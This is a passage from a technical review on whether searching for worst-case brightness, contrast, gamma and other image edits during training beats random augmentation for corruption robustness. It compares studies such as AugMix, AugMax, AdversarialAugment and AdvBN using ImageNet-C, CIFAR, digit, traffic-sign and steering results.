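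Even the 20 points could come partly from more varied training images rather than from the search itself. The researchers generated one random version of each image and reused it, whereas color jitter keeps drawing new settings. The gradient search also produced new harmful versions throughout training.

Every version of this attack also included hue and rotation. The closest test to a purely photometric one combined brightness and gain with pixel noise. The searched network scored 30.7% in that test, and the better random control scored 21.2%. A control with fresh random settings in each epoch would have been a much better comparison and would have taken very little compute.

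### Why gradient search worked in one study and failed in the other

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient search to a loss that rises and falls many times as a setting changes. Hsiung and colleagues also describe the loss as highly complex and non-convex. Their attack succeeds about 2% less often if it continues after first fooling the network, because a later step can move to a less harmful setting.

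The choice of image changes probably explains part of the difference. Sehwag's group tested gradient search over a varied set that included impulse noise and artificial clouds. Such changes can produce a new random pattern each time, so the loss can jump even when the setting barely changes. Hsiung's group used smooth formulas and fairly narrow ranges. A loss curve with many peaks between a very dark and a very bright image may have only one or two between brightness shifts of −0.2 and 0.2.

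Restarting the gradient search from several points also makes it less likely to stop at a local maximum. In their comparison with grid search, Hsiung and colleagues used five starting points with ten steps each, which takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 steps for five changes. A grid with ten values per change has 100,000 combinations, and the gradient search found more failures with much less computation.

That advantage disappears when only one setting varies. Gradient search with five starts of ten steps each needs 50 evaluations, as many as a worst-of-50 search, plus a backward pass for each step. Random draws therefore take less compute, and they can't get stuck in a local optimum. The researchers tested gradient search against a grid but not against random draws, so their result does not show that gradient search would beat worst-of-k for brightness or gamma alone.

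Gradient search was also weaker when it adjusted all the settings at once. Adjusting the five changes one after another fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 images it normally labeled correctly, while adjusting them together fooled it on only 30.9%. Measured robust accuracy can therefore differ greatly for the same network and ranges, depending on how the search adjusts the settings.

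Hsiung and colleagues also plotted the loss of selected images across each range. The curves for their trained network were lower, flatter and smoother than those for ordinary or noise-trained networks. When a curve is flat, the average loss is close to the maximum. If training on random changes flattens the curve just as much, searching for the worst change has no advantage, but the plots do not include a network trained on random changes.

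### How the training ranges compare with ImageNet-C

Neither paper reports accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the ranges that Hsiung and colleagues use overlap very little with the benchmark. Brightness shifts of up to 0.2 reach only the first two of the five severities on gray images. The saturation range of 0.7 to 1.3 includes none of the five saturation settings.

A gain followed by a brightness shift can reduce contrast in the benchmark's sense, though a gain alone does not. Multiplying pixel values by 0.7 and adding 0.15 changes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.22, 0.5 and 0.78, which is a contrast factor of 0.7 about middle gray. Training cannot lower the contrast factor below 0.7, while even the mildest contrast corruption uses 0.4. The method also starts from a noise-trained network, and such networks often do very badly on ImageNet-C's contrast images. Good results on those images would therefore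 be surprising.

The training range includes moderate darkening, which ImageNet-C lacks. At the darkest combination, a gain of 0.7 followed by a shift of −0.2, middle gray falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and white falls to 0.5. Training on such dark images might help with photographs taken at dusk, although neither study tested any.

Sehwag and colleagues limit each change to a range that preserves visual quality, but the main text doesn't give the limits for brightness and gamma. Their photometric attacks lower an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy by about 35 points, compared with 7 and 4 points for Hsiung's group, so their range is probably much wider. Sehwag's baseline was trained without augmentation, which may account for some of this gap. A wider range would overlap more with the benchmark's brightness test and make the good results from random training more impressive.

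### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train an ImageNet classifier on worst-case global photometric settings and compare it with one trained on random settings from the same range. In the closest experiment, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained networks for a different task, estimating the color of the light in a photograph so that software can correct a color cast (*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*).

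The training method changes a photograph's brightness with a curve of 32 straight segments that maps each old brightness to a new one. Such a curve can approximate a gamma change. Training starts from the curve that leaves brightness unchanged, takes a single gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and then blends the altered photograph with the original in a random proportion. An additional loss term encourages the network to extract similar features from both.

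One experiment replaced the harmful curves with random brightness changes and kept the additional loss term. The table gives the median error, measured as the angle in degrees between the estimated and true light colors, on two sets of real photographs.

| Training of the C4 network | ColorChecker | Cube+ |
|---|---|---|
| No brightness changes | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Random changes, with the extra term | 1.13 | 0.99 |
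| Harmful changes, without the extra term | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Harmful changes, with the extra term | 1.05 | 0.89 |

Replacing random changes with harmful ones reduced the median error by 7% on ColorChecker and 10% on Cube+. This result on real photographs favors searching for harmful changes, but it comes from one network with one random seed. Xie and colleagues describe the control only as a random brightness transformation, so its changes may have been too strong or too weak. Strength matters, since the best of the fixed step sizes they tried for the harmful changes with this network was 0.05 on ColorChecker and 0.15 on Cube+. A curve with 32 adjustable parts also gives a search many more possible changes to choose from than a single gamma value does.

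Some researchers have gone back to random settings because searching for the worst ones takes too much computation. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), for example, trained models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They write down a worst-case objective over saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but replace the search with uniform random draws from wide ranges. They call the method adversarial training, but it is in effect strong color jitter with added sharpness changes.

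Random training was still very effective against lighting chosen to cause failures. On one set of simulated tasks, a spotlight with optimized color, height and intensity lowered an unprotected model's success rate from 89.4% to zero. A model trained on random changes to color, including hue, and to sharpness succeeded in 89.8% of trials under normal light and 93.2% under the optimized spotlight. The spotlight harmed this model no more than randomly chosen lighting, so the search for harmful settings may have missed this model's weaknesses.

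Training with random hue changes lowered a real robot's success rate from 78.8% to 48.8% when it had to choose between a red ball and a blue one under normal light. When training left hue alone but kept the other random changes, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials, and in 88.8% under an adversarial spotlight. Watanabe and colleagues found that the model trained on hue changes worked equally well on gray images, which suggests that it had learned to ignore color. Hsiung and colleagues also trained on every possible hue, which may have contributed to their network's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

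Searching for difficult settings is much more valuable when many settings interact. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained networks on computer-generated scenes controlled by 13 to 69 numbers, which set properties such as object shape, layout and, in some tasks, lighting. Across four tasks, searching for difficult scenes during training reduced the largest error they could find about threefold, compared with uniform random training.

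In one task, the network estimates the direction that each point on a surface faces. The scenes have 25 settings, two of which control the light. Compared with training on random scenes, training with the search reduced the largest error found from 43.4 to 16.0 degrees but raised the median error from 0.9 to 1.7 degrees. Random sampling had missed the randomly trained network's worst failures during training, and it missed them again in a test on 65,536 random scenes, where that network's largest error was only 5.5 degrees.

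Nugent and Deng also avoid much of the extra computation in worst-of-k training. Worst-of-10 training discards nine of the ten images it evaluates. Their method trains on every scene and uses the errors to choose where to sample next, so it is about as fast as random training. Concentrating only on the hardest scenes in each random batch worked much less well, with a largest error of 38.4 degrees, so most of the benefit came from returning to regions where the network had already failed.

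A worst-case search over brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation has only four parameters to adjust. No published experiment appears to show whether four are enough for it to outperform color jitter.

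## Experiments that compare random and adversarial augmentation on ImageNet-C

Researchers have tested several adversarial training methods on ImageNet-C alongside random ones such as AugMix. None of the adversarial methods searches over brightness, contrast and gamma alone, but the results still give some idea of how much random augmentation improves accuracy by itself and how much an adversarial search can add.

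### AugMix on brightness and contrast

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with AugMix and several other methods. They left brightness, contrast and color edits out of both AugMix and AutoAugment. The table gives each network's error on unaltered photographs and its corruption errors (CE), which are relative to AlexNet's, all in percent. The "random edits" row uses AugMix's operations without the mixing or the consistency penalty. Stylized ImageNet adds training photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

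| Training | Clean error | Brightness CE | Contrast CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 79 | 80.6 |
| Random edits | 23.6 | 61 | 75 | 76.1 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 56 | 70 | 72.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 65 | 69 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 58 | 58 | 68.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 59 | 52 | 64.9 |

AugMix lowered the ordinary error rate from about 37% to 33% on brightness and from 67% to 49% on contrast. Clean error also fell by 1.5 points, so only part of the brightness gain is specific to brightness. Together, the two corruptions account for less than 2 points of the 12-point drop in mCE. The study has no results for saturate.

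Part of the 18-point gain on contrast may come from two operations that AugMix keeps. Autocontrast stretches an image's pixel values to the full range, and equalization spreads them evenly across it. Both change contrast, although they usually raise it and the corruption lowers it. Blending could also contribute, because combining shifted or rotated copies of a photograph weakens its fine detail. For example, if an image has stripes that alternate between 0.3 and 0.7, blending 70% of it with 30% of a copy shifted by one stripe gives stripes of 0.42 and 0.58. This multiplies the stripes' contrast by 0.4, as ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting does, but broad areas of light and dark keep most of their contrast.

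The results suggest that mixing helps with contrast, because random edits without mixing include the same two operations but lowered contrast CE by only 4 points, compared with 21 for AugMix. But AugMix also has the consistency penalty, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained it for 180 epochs, apparently twice as long as the standard network. They tested mixing and the penalty separately only on CIFAR-10-C, where a standard network had an average error of 26.9% and random edits lowered it to 17.0%. Adding the penalty to the random edits lowered the error to 14.7%, adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%.

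AugMix's gain on brightness depends heavily on the baseline. The ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's study had the same clean error as the standard network here, but its CE was 57% on brightness and 71% on contrast. AugMix is 13 points better than that ResNet-50 on contrast but 1 point worse on brightness. The two networks with ordinary training differ by 8 points on brightness, slightly more than AugMix's 7-point gain over the standard network here.

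AugMix also made predictions steadier. ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by getting brighter. In the brightness sequences, the standard network's prediction changed 65% as often as AlexNet's, and the AugMix network's changed 46% as often. This is not evidence of higher accuracy, because a steady prediction can still be wrong.

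### Similarity between training edits and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied why random edits help with some corruptions and not others. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations, five geometric and four affecting color. They checked whether a network made fewer errors on a corruption when its training edits resembled that corruption.

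To measure resemblance, they used the features of a separate network, meaning the numbers in its last hidden layer. Let g(x) be the features of photograph x. The effect of an edit or corruption t is the average change it causes:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, g(t(x)) - g(x) \,\big]$$

The distance between a set of training edits A and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest edit in the set:

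$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

Each set contained 100,000 sampled edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means that both rank the networks identically. The correlation was 0.66 for contrast and 0.68 for fog. For brightness it was only 0.27, and it fell to 0.08 when another type of network supplied the features. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that varies a lot between photographs. The correlation may also be low because CIFAR-10-C's brightness changes cause few errors, so the networks' error rates differ little.

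An edit can help even when it appears in few training images. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. Similarly, Sehwag and colleagues found that changing brightness and gamma in about one in twelve training images gave most of the benefit.

In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix edits and trained only on those closest to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. This raised accuracy by about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while training only on the least similar edits lowered it by about 5 points. A worst-case search also makes training use some edits more often than others. If the result carries over, such a search would add little accuracy when random training already includes suitable edits. However, the edits most similar to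 a corruption aren't necessarily the ones with the highest loss, and AugMix leaves out the adjustable brightness and contrast edits that a photometric search would use.

Gains on ImageNet-C carry over only partly to other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's average error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C but only 5.3 on the new benchmark. AutoAugment lowered it by 3.1 and 2.0 points, respectively.

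None of the ten new corruptions is a global photometric change. The closest may be brown noise, which adds broad light and dark patches that look a little like uneven lighting. Error on brown noise was 37.5% for the ordinary network, 38.8% for AugMix and 34.5% for AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment lowered brown-noise error by almost 10 points, while AugMix again did not help. AutoAugment normally includes the adjustable brightness and contrast edits that AugMix leaves out, which might explain the difference, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

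Neither study measures the effect of plain color jitter. Hendrycks and colleagues prepared their images with random cropping and mirroring. Mintun and colleagues turned off the color jitter in their ImageNet training recipe and did not train any networks with it on for comparison. Some standard recipes include jitter, so a published "standard" network may have been trained with it. This could explain some of the 8-point difference between the two ResNet-50 baselines, as could other differences in training.

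### AugMax: searching for harmful mixing weights

Wang and colleagues developed AugMax, a partly adversarial version of AugMix. It still chooses the edits and their strengths at random, but then adjusts the mixing weights to raise the loss. On ImageNet, this adjustment takes up to five gradient steps and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the blended image. The table gives results for ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, and training times on one graphics processor.

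| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.8% | 30.9% | 87.5% | 2,669 |
| AugMix | 68.1% | 34.6% | 83.1% | 3,622 |
| AugMax | 67.6% | 35.0% | 82.6% | 5,264 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 65.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% | – |
| DeepAugment with AugMax | 64.4% | 46.6% | 68.5% | – |

AugMax was 0.4 points more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet-C, or 0.7 points when both included DeepAugment. AugMax took 1.45 times as long to train as AugMix, which added about 41 hours over 90 epochs. Pixel-noise adversarial training took about ten times as long as AugMix.

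AugMax's gain on ImageNet-C is small enough to be due to chance. When Mintun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix five times, its average error on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the AugMax figures appear to come from single runs. A larger network might benefit more. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the largest of three networks gained the most from AugMax, 3.0 and 3.5 points.

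AugMix and AugMax also differ in ways other than the search. AugMix attaches the correct label only to the unaltered photograph, while AugMax attaches it to the harmful blend as well. AugMax networks also have different normalization layers. The usual method, batch normalization, standardizes each feature channel with the mean and variance of a whole batch of photographs during training, and with stored averages afterward. Wang and colleagues instead send half of the channels through instance normalization, which standardizes each photograph separately, and the other half through batch normalization with separate statistics for ordinary and altered images.

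They tested these layers separately only on CIFAR, with three training runs per entry. The table gives accuracy on the corrupted images in percent.

| Normalization | AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | AugMax, CIFAR-10-C | AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | AugMax, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | 89.01 | – | 64.56 | – |
| Separate batch statistics | 89.11 | 89.60 | 64.07 | 65.06 |
| The same, with instance normalization | 89.74 | 90.67 | 65.02 | 66.35 |

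AugMax beat AugMix by 0.49 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.99 on CIFAR-100-C without instance normalization, and by 0.93 and 1.33 points with it. Instance normalization added 0.63 and 0.95 points to AugMix, and 1.07 and 1.29 to AugMax, so it contributed about as much as the adversarial search. No such breakdown exists for ImageNet, where normalization alone could account for the whole 0.4-point difference.

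Instance normalization could help with contrast directly. Each output of the first layer is a weighted sum of nearby pixels, so changes in gain, offset and contrast cancel out in that layer's normalized channels, as they do in standardized pixel values, apart from clipping, rounding and small effects at the image border. The network gets this protection without training on harmful images. But only half of the channels are normalized this way, and the published results are averages over all corruptions, so they don't show whether contrast improved more than the rest.

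Wang and colleagues also searched over the strengths of the edits, such as rotation angles and shift distances. Their control, AdvMix, draws five sets of strengths from the same ranges as AugMix, keeps the set with the highest loss, and leaves the mixing weights random. With a ResNet-18, AugMix scored 78.2% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 62.7% on corrupted ones, while AdvMix scored 72.4% and 56.9%. When they also made the mixing weights adversarial and added a stronger geometric attack, accuracy on corrupted images fell to 38.7%, below the 48.5% of a standard network.

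Training on the hardest of several random edits can lower accuracy on corrupted images by several points. This may not hold for photometric edits, because a large spatial shift can push an object partly out of the picture, while a moderate brightness change leaves it visible.

### AdversarialAugment: searching the weights of image-processing networks

Calian and colleagues gave the search much more freedom by having AdversarialAugment adjust the weights of an image-processing network. They used four such networks. One increases image resolution (EDSR), one fills in missing pixels (U-Net), and two compress and reconstruct images (CAE and VQ-VAE). If an altered photograph differed too much from the original, they blended the two.

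To save computation, they trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels and used three search steps per photograph. In the four-network version, each image-processing network altered a quarter of the photographs. The table gives ordinary error rates in percent, except in the last column. It has no column for saturate because the study's tables leave it out.

| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | mCE |
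|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1 | 35.8 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| AugMix | 25.8 | 34.7 | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 27.8 | 33.8 | 58.2 | 73.0 |
| AdversarialAugment, four networks | 26.8 | 31.7 | 48.5 | 75.0 |
| The same, with AugMix | 28.3 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 72.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 28.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 70.1 |
| All three methods | 30.7 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 62.9 |

AugMix again reduced error on contrast by a lot, 16 points, but on brightness by only about 1 point. All the classifiers trained for 90 epochs, and AugMix slightly raised clean error instead of lowering it. Longer training may therefore have produced part of the brightness gain that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

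The four-network version lowered the error by 4 points on brightness and 15 on contrast. Of the 15 corruptions, it makes the fewest mistakes on brightness, even though EDSR and CAE could not reproduce CIFAR-10-C's brightness changes well. The standard classifier also makes its fewest mistakes on brightness, which makes this result less surprising.

A better measure is how many more mistakes occur on brightened photographs than on unaltered ones. The training reduced these extra mistakes from 10.7 to 4.9 per hundred photographs. Calian and colleagues' examples of altered photographs show color shifts both across the whole image and in parts of it. The reproduction test also left out U-Net and VQ-VAE, so the four networks together may cover brightness changes better than that test suggests.

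An adversarial search can help or do harm, depending on which image-processing network supplies the alterations. With U-Net alone, contrast error fell to 48.4%, and with EDSR alone it fell to 56.7%. With either of the two compression networks, it rose to about 65%, higher than with standard training.

DeepAugment is the nearest random counterpart to AdversarialAugment, since it distorts EDSR and CAE with hand-designed random operations. It had a lower mCE than the four-network version of AdversarialAugment but did worse on brightness and much worse on contrast. The contrast difference may have more to do with U-Net, which DeepAugment lacks, than with the adversarial search. With EDSR alone, AdversarialAugment had errors of 33.6% on brightness and 56.7% on contrast, close to DeepAugment's 33.8% and 58.2%.

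Combining methods kept lowering mCE, and the combination of all three has by far the best mCE. But it makes more mistakes on brightened photographs than the four-network version alone, because its clean error is almost 4 points higher. It is therefore not the best choice for someone who cares mainly about overexposed photographs.

### Random and adversarial weight changes

Calian and colleagues compared random and adversarial changes to the weights of the EDSR network on CIFAR-10-C. With zero search steps, training uses a random change. The table gives error rates in percent.

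| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.8 | 10.1 | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Random changes (0 steps) | 9.0 | 10.5 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| 2 search steps | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| 4 search steps | 7.0 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| 10 search steps | 6.6 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 15.5 |

Random changes were hardly better than no changes, while two search steps cut the contrast error by more than half. Further steps lowered the brightness error a little but did not lower the contrast error. Calian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary for the most robust models, and the evidence strongly supports this for their method.

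The result probably doesn't carry over to brightness or gamma, because EDSR has about 1.37 million weights, while photometric augmentation has only a few settings. In a space with n dimensions, a random step typically has about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. For EDSR that is less than a thousandth, so a random change to the weights almost never moves far in a harmful direction. The fraction is about 58% with three photometric settings and 100% with gamma alone, because a random change to gamma can only brighten or darken the image.

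The random changes were also weaker, because Calian and colleagues drew their size uniformly between zero and the permitted maximum, while the search could keep moving toward that maximum. Some of the difference may therefore come from stronger changes rather than better-chosen ones. A control with random changes at the maximum size would have separated the two effects.

### AdvBN: searching over feature means and variances

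Shu, Wu and colleagues, in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, made the harmful changes inside the classifier instead of in the photograph. They built on earlier work showing that the mean and variance of a network's features carry much of an image's style. Their method, AdvBN, changes a feature f in a channel with mean μ to

$$f' = \delta_\sigma (f - \mu) + \delta_\mu \, \mu$$

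and searches for the two factors that raise the loss most. When δ_μ is 1, this is the formula for a contrast change, applied to a feature channel instead of to pixels. In the main experiments, both factors could range from −0.1 to 2.1, separately for each channel. A δ_σ of 0 removes all variation from a channel, and a negative value inverts it. One set of factors applies to a whole batch of 256 photographs.

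Shu and colleagues inserted AdvBN after an early block of layers in trained ResNet-50 networks, then fine-tuned the later layers for 20 epochs on ordinary and altered features. Each adversarial search took six gradient steps. The table gives mCE in percent. CutMix pastes part of one training photograph into another, and Fast AutoAugment is a faster way to choose AutoAugment's edits.

| Starting method | Without AdvBN | With AdvBN |
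|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| CutMix | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| AutoAugment | 72.1 | 68.6 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 64.6 |

The AutoAugment row is the fairest comparison, because Shu and colleagues also fine-tuned that network for 20 epochs without AdvBN. In the other rows, some of the gain could come from the additional training. With AutoAugment, mCE rose from 68.6% to 75.0% when they moved AdvBN from after the early block to after a much later one.

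The study has no control with random factors. The closest comparison is MoEx, which replaces the mean and variance of a photograph's features with those of another photograph. Combining MoEx with CutMix gave an mCE of 74.8%, no better than CutMix alone, while adding AdvBN to CutMix lowered mCE by 2.6 points. These results favor adversarial search, but MoEx and AdvBN differ in more than how they choose the new means and variances.

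AdvBN helps less on photometric corruptions than its improvement in mCE suggests. Added to standard training, it lowered CE from 57% to 54% on brightness and from 71% to 66% on contrast. The ordinary error rate fell by about 2 points on brightness and 4 on contrast. Added to AugMix, AdvBN lowered the average error on brightness from 30.6% to 29.2% but raised it on contrast from 49.0% to 50.6%. It helped much more on noise, lowering the error from 94% to 84% at the strongest Gaussian noise setting, for example.

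The same AugMix network had an error rate of 29% at the mildest contrast setting, 59% at the fourth and 85% at the fifth. Most of the mistakes that better contrast training could still prevent are therefore on images with very low contrast.

Shu and colleagues also tested on ImageNet photographs processed with 20 Instagram filters, which people use to change colors and tones. AdvBN raised a standard network's accuracy from 67.2% to 69.5%. AugMix reached 70.4% without any search, and the two together reached 71.1%.

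### What the searches adjust

These three methods search very different spaces, and none of them is limited to global photometric settings.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case photometric training | Brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation | 1 to 4 |
| AugMax | Mixing weights for each photograph | 4 |
| AdvBN | Two factors per feature channel, for each batch | 512 |
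| AdversarialAugment | Weights of an image-processing network, for each photograph | About 59,000 to 2.2 million |

Of the three methods, AugMax searches the space closest in size to a photometric one, and its search improved least on random augmentation. AdversarialAugment has the largest space, and random changes within it gave almost no improvement. These results fit the mathematical argument that searching helps when many settings interact. But three methods are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in their networks, datasets and training.

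Calian and colleagues note that image-processing networks are poor at changes that affect a whole image, and suggest replacing them with a simple module that applies a single geometric transformation. A module with brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation settings would turn AdversarialAugment into worst-case photometric training. With zero search steps, it would apply random color jitter plus gamma changes, so researchers could use the same program to compare random and worst-case training over identical ranges. A full comparison would also include an AugMix network trained with the same photometric edits.

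## Tests on digits, traffic signs, steering and medical images

Researchers have compared random and harmful photometric settings more directly on tasks other than ImageNet. On digits, where each training edit combined three changes, searching for harmful settings worked clearly better than choosing them at random. On traffic signs and in steering, random settings often worked about as well. These results may not hold for ImageNet, because most of the classifiers choose among 14 categories or fewer, and the steering networks predict an angle.

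### Digits: harmful combinations of edits

In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. The image edits they used are almost all photometric. Brightness, contrast and color factors range from 0.6 to 1.4 (0.8 to 1.2 for brightness in some experiments), and the red, green and blue channels can each shift by up to 120 of 255 levels (30 in some experiments). The set also includes autocontrast, sharpening, conversion to gray, and solarizing, which inverts pixels above a threshold. Counting each strength separately, there are 211 edits and about 9.4 million sequences of three.

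Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains only "no change".
2. Train for 10,000 updates, altering each image with a combination drawn at random from the list.
3. Search for a combination that gives the current network very low accuracy on 1,000 training images, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has 100 harmful combinations.

Volpi and Murino tried random search, which tests 100 combinations of edits and keeps the most harmful, and evolutionary search, which starts with ten combinations and runs for ten generations. In each generation, evolutionary search favors the more harmful combinations, swaps edits between them, and replaces each edit with a random one 10% of the time.

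Worst-case photometric training searches for the most harmful setting for each photograph, but this method searches for one combination that harms many images at once, so it needs little computation. Random search evaluates 10 million altered images over 1 million training updates, or ten per update, while a worst-of-10 search would evaluate ten versions of every image in every batch.

The control uses the same edits and ranges and trains for the same number of updates, but it picks at random from all 9.4 million combinations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six training runs. SYN contains computer-generated digits, MNIST-M contains MNIST digits on colored backgrounds, and USPS contains handwritten digits from mail.

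| Test images | Ordinary training | Random combinations | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, most harmful combination found | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| SVHN house numbers | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| SYN | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| MNIST-M | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| USPS | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

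Evolutionary search beat random combinations by 9 points on house numbers and 6.5 on MNIST-M, but by only 2 on SYN and 1 on USPS. The 9-point difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that searching can improve accuracy on images from new sources, not only on images altered by the same edits.

Rare combinations probably explain part of the advantage. In tests of an ordinary network, evolutionary search found combinations more harmful than 99.9% of random ones in only 1,000 evaluations. But the search also fills its list with strong edits, while the control trains on many mild ones. A control that drew only strong settings at random might have reduced the advantage somewhat. MNIST digits also barely vary in lighting or color, so a network can learn much more from training edits on them than on ImageNet photographs.

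The advantage was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with five edits in sequence, accuracy under the most harmful combination was 86.2% after random training and 91.3% after evolutionary search. On STL, another photo dataset with nearly the same categories, the figures were 50.3% and 53.4%. However, the random control trained for 200 epochs, while the search method took 500 epochs just to build its list. Longer training could account for some of the 3-point gain on STL.

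Volpi and Murino also trained networks to label every pixel in street scenes. The most harmful edits they found lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 86% to 31%. Training on random edits raised it to 81.1%, and searching for harmful edits during training added only about 1 more point. Some of the software-edited scenes resemble streets at dawn or sunset.

### Traffic signs: changes learned from images

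Some changes in lighting or weather have no simple formula. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* uses a neural network to learn the change from two collections of images, such as signs in clear weather and signs in snow. The images don't need labels, and the two collections can show different scenes. The network separates an image's content from its conditions and describes the conditions with a few numbers (eight in most of the published examples). Changing those numbers produces new versions of the same sign under different conditions.

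The researchers trained such networks to change brightness in house numbers, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, and to change contrast in house numbers. The work is also a chapter in Alexander Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. A network that learns from real dark photographs could in principle reproduce the noise and color shifts of low light, which a gamma change does not reproduce.

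Classifier training can then choose the numbers at random, by worst-of-k search, or by following the gradient of the loss. All three methods use the same learned changes, so random training is a control for the other two, with matching ranges.

The published pseudocode for worst-of-k search is weaker than it sounds. It draws settings for a whole batch of images k times and keeps the draw with the highest total loss, instead of choosing the worst setting for each image separately. Suppose that the losses vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution. Choosing the worst of ten settings for each image raises its loss by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. Choosing the worst of ten draws for a batch of 64 raises the average loss by only

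$$\frac{1.54}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 0.19$$

standard deviations, which is little different from random training.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches on 32-by-32-pixel images of 14 kinds of traffic sign, using a small four-layer network. They tested snow and rain, so the results are only indirect evidence about brightness and contrast. The table gives accuracy in percent on the most severe test images, averaged over five runs. In the last column, training used milder rain, at severity 2 instead of 5.

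| Training | Snow | Rain | Rain, milder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 76.1 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.2 | 59.5 | – |
| Gradient search | 75.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

Worst-of-10 and random training had almost the same accuracy, as expected if the search worked on whole batches. Gradient search made no difference in snow but gained about 4 points in rain. With milder training, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is 1.0 to 7.2 points.

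The range of rain severity used in training affected accuracy more than gradient search did. Training on milder rain instead of severe rain raised accuracy by about 7 points with both random settings and gradient search, even though the test images had severe rain. Random training on severe rain barely improved on an ordinary network, which scored 57.9% on those images.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues stress that random training and gradient search did not differ significantly in three of four comparisons. Two of the four measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The other two measured accuracy itself, and gradient search did significantly better in one of them.

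AugMix scored only 29.7% in severe rain, far below ordinary training, though this version lacked the usual consistency penalty. But for brightness and contrast, according to Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, earlier studies found that AugMix and similar methods matched or beat the learned approaches on accuracy, while gradient search often had the best calibration. A learned model may add little for these changes because they have simple formulas.

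### Steering: the most harmful level of each change

Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, trained networks to predict a steering angle from a single image taken by a car's front camera. They altered the images in nine ways: by changing red, green, blue, hue, saturation or value (the V in HSV), and by adding blur, noise or lens distortion. Each channel can move toward its lowest or highest value L:

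$$v' = \alpha L + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

With α = 0.5, lightening the V channel changes gray pixels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. This brightens the image and halves its contrast without clipping. Darkening changes the same pixels to about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.47, slightly more than half their original values, because Shen and colleagues set the lower limit for V slightly above 0 to avoid a completely black image.

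They first choose a few levels for each change, spaced more closely where steering accuracy drops fastest. Before each round of training, they test the network at every level and pick the most harmful one for each of the nine changes. They then train on nine altered copies of the dataset plus the original, and finish by training on unaltered images alone. As in Volpi and Murino's method, the search chooses one setting for all images.

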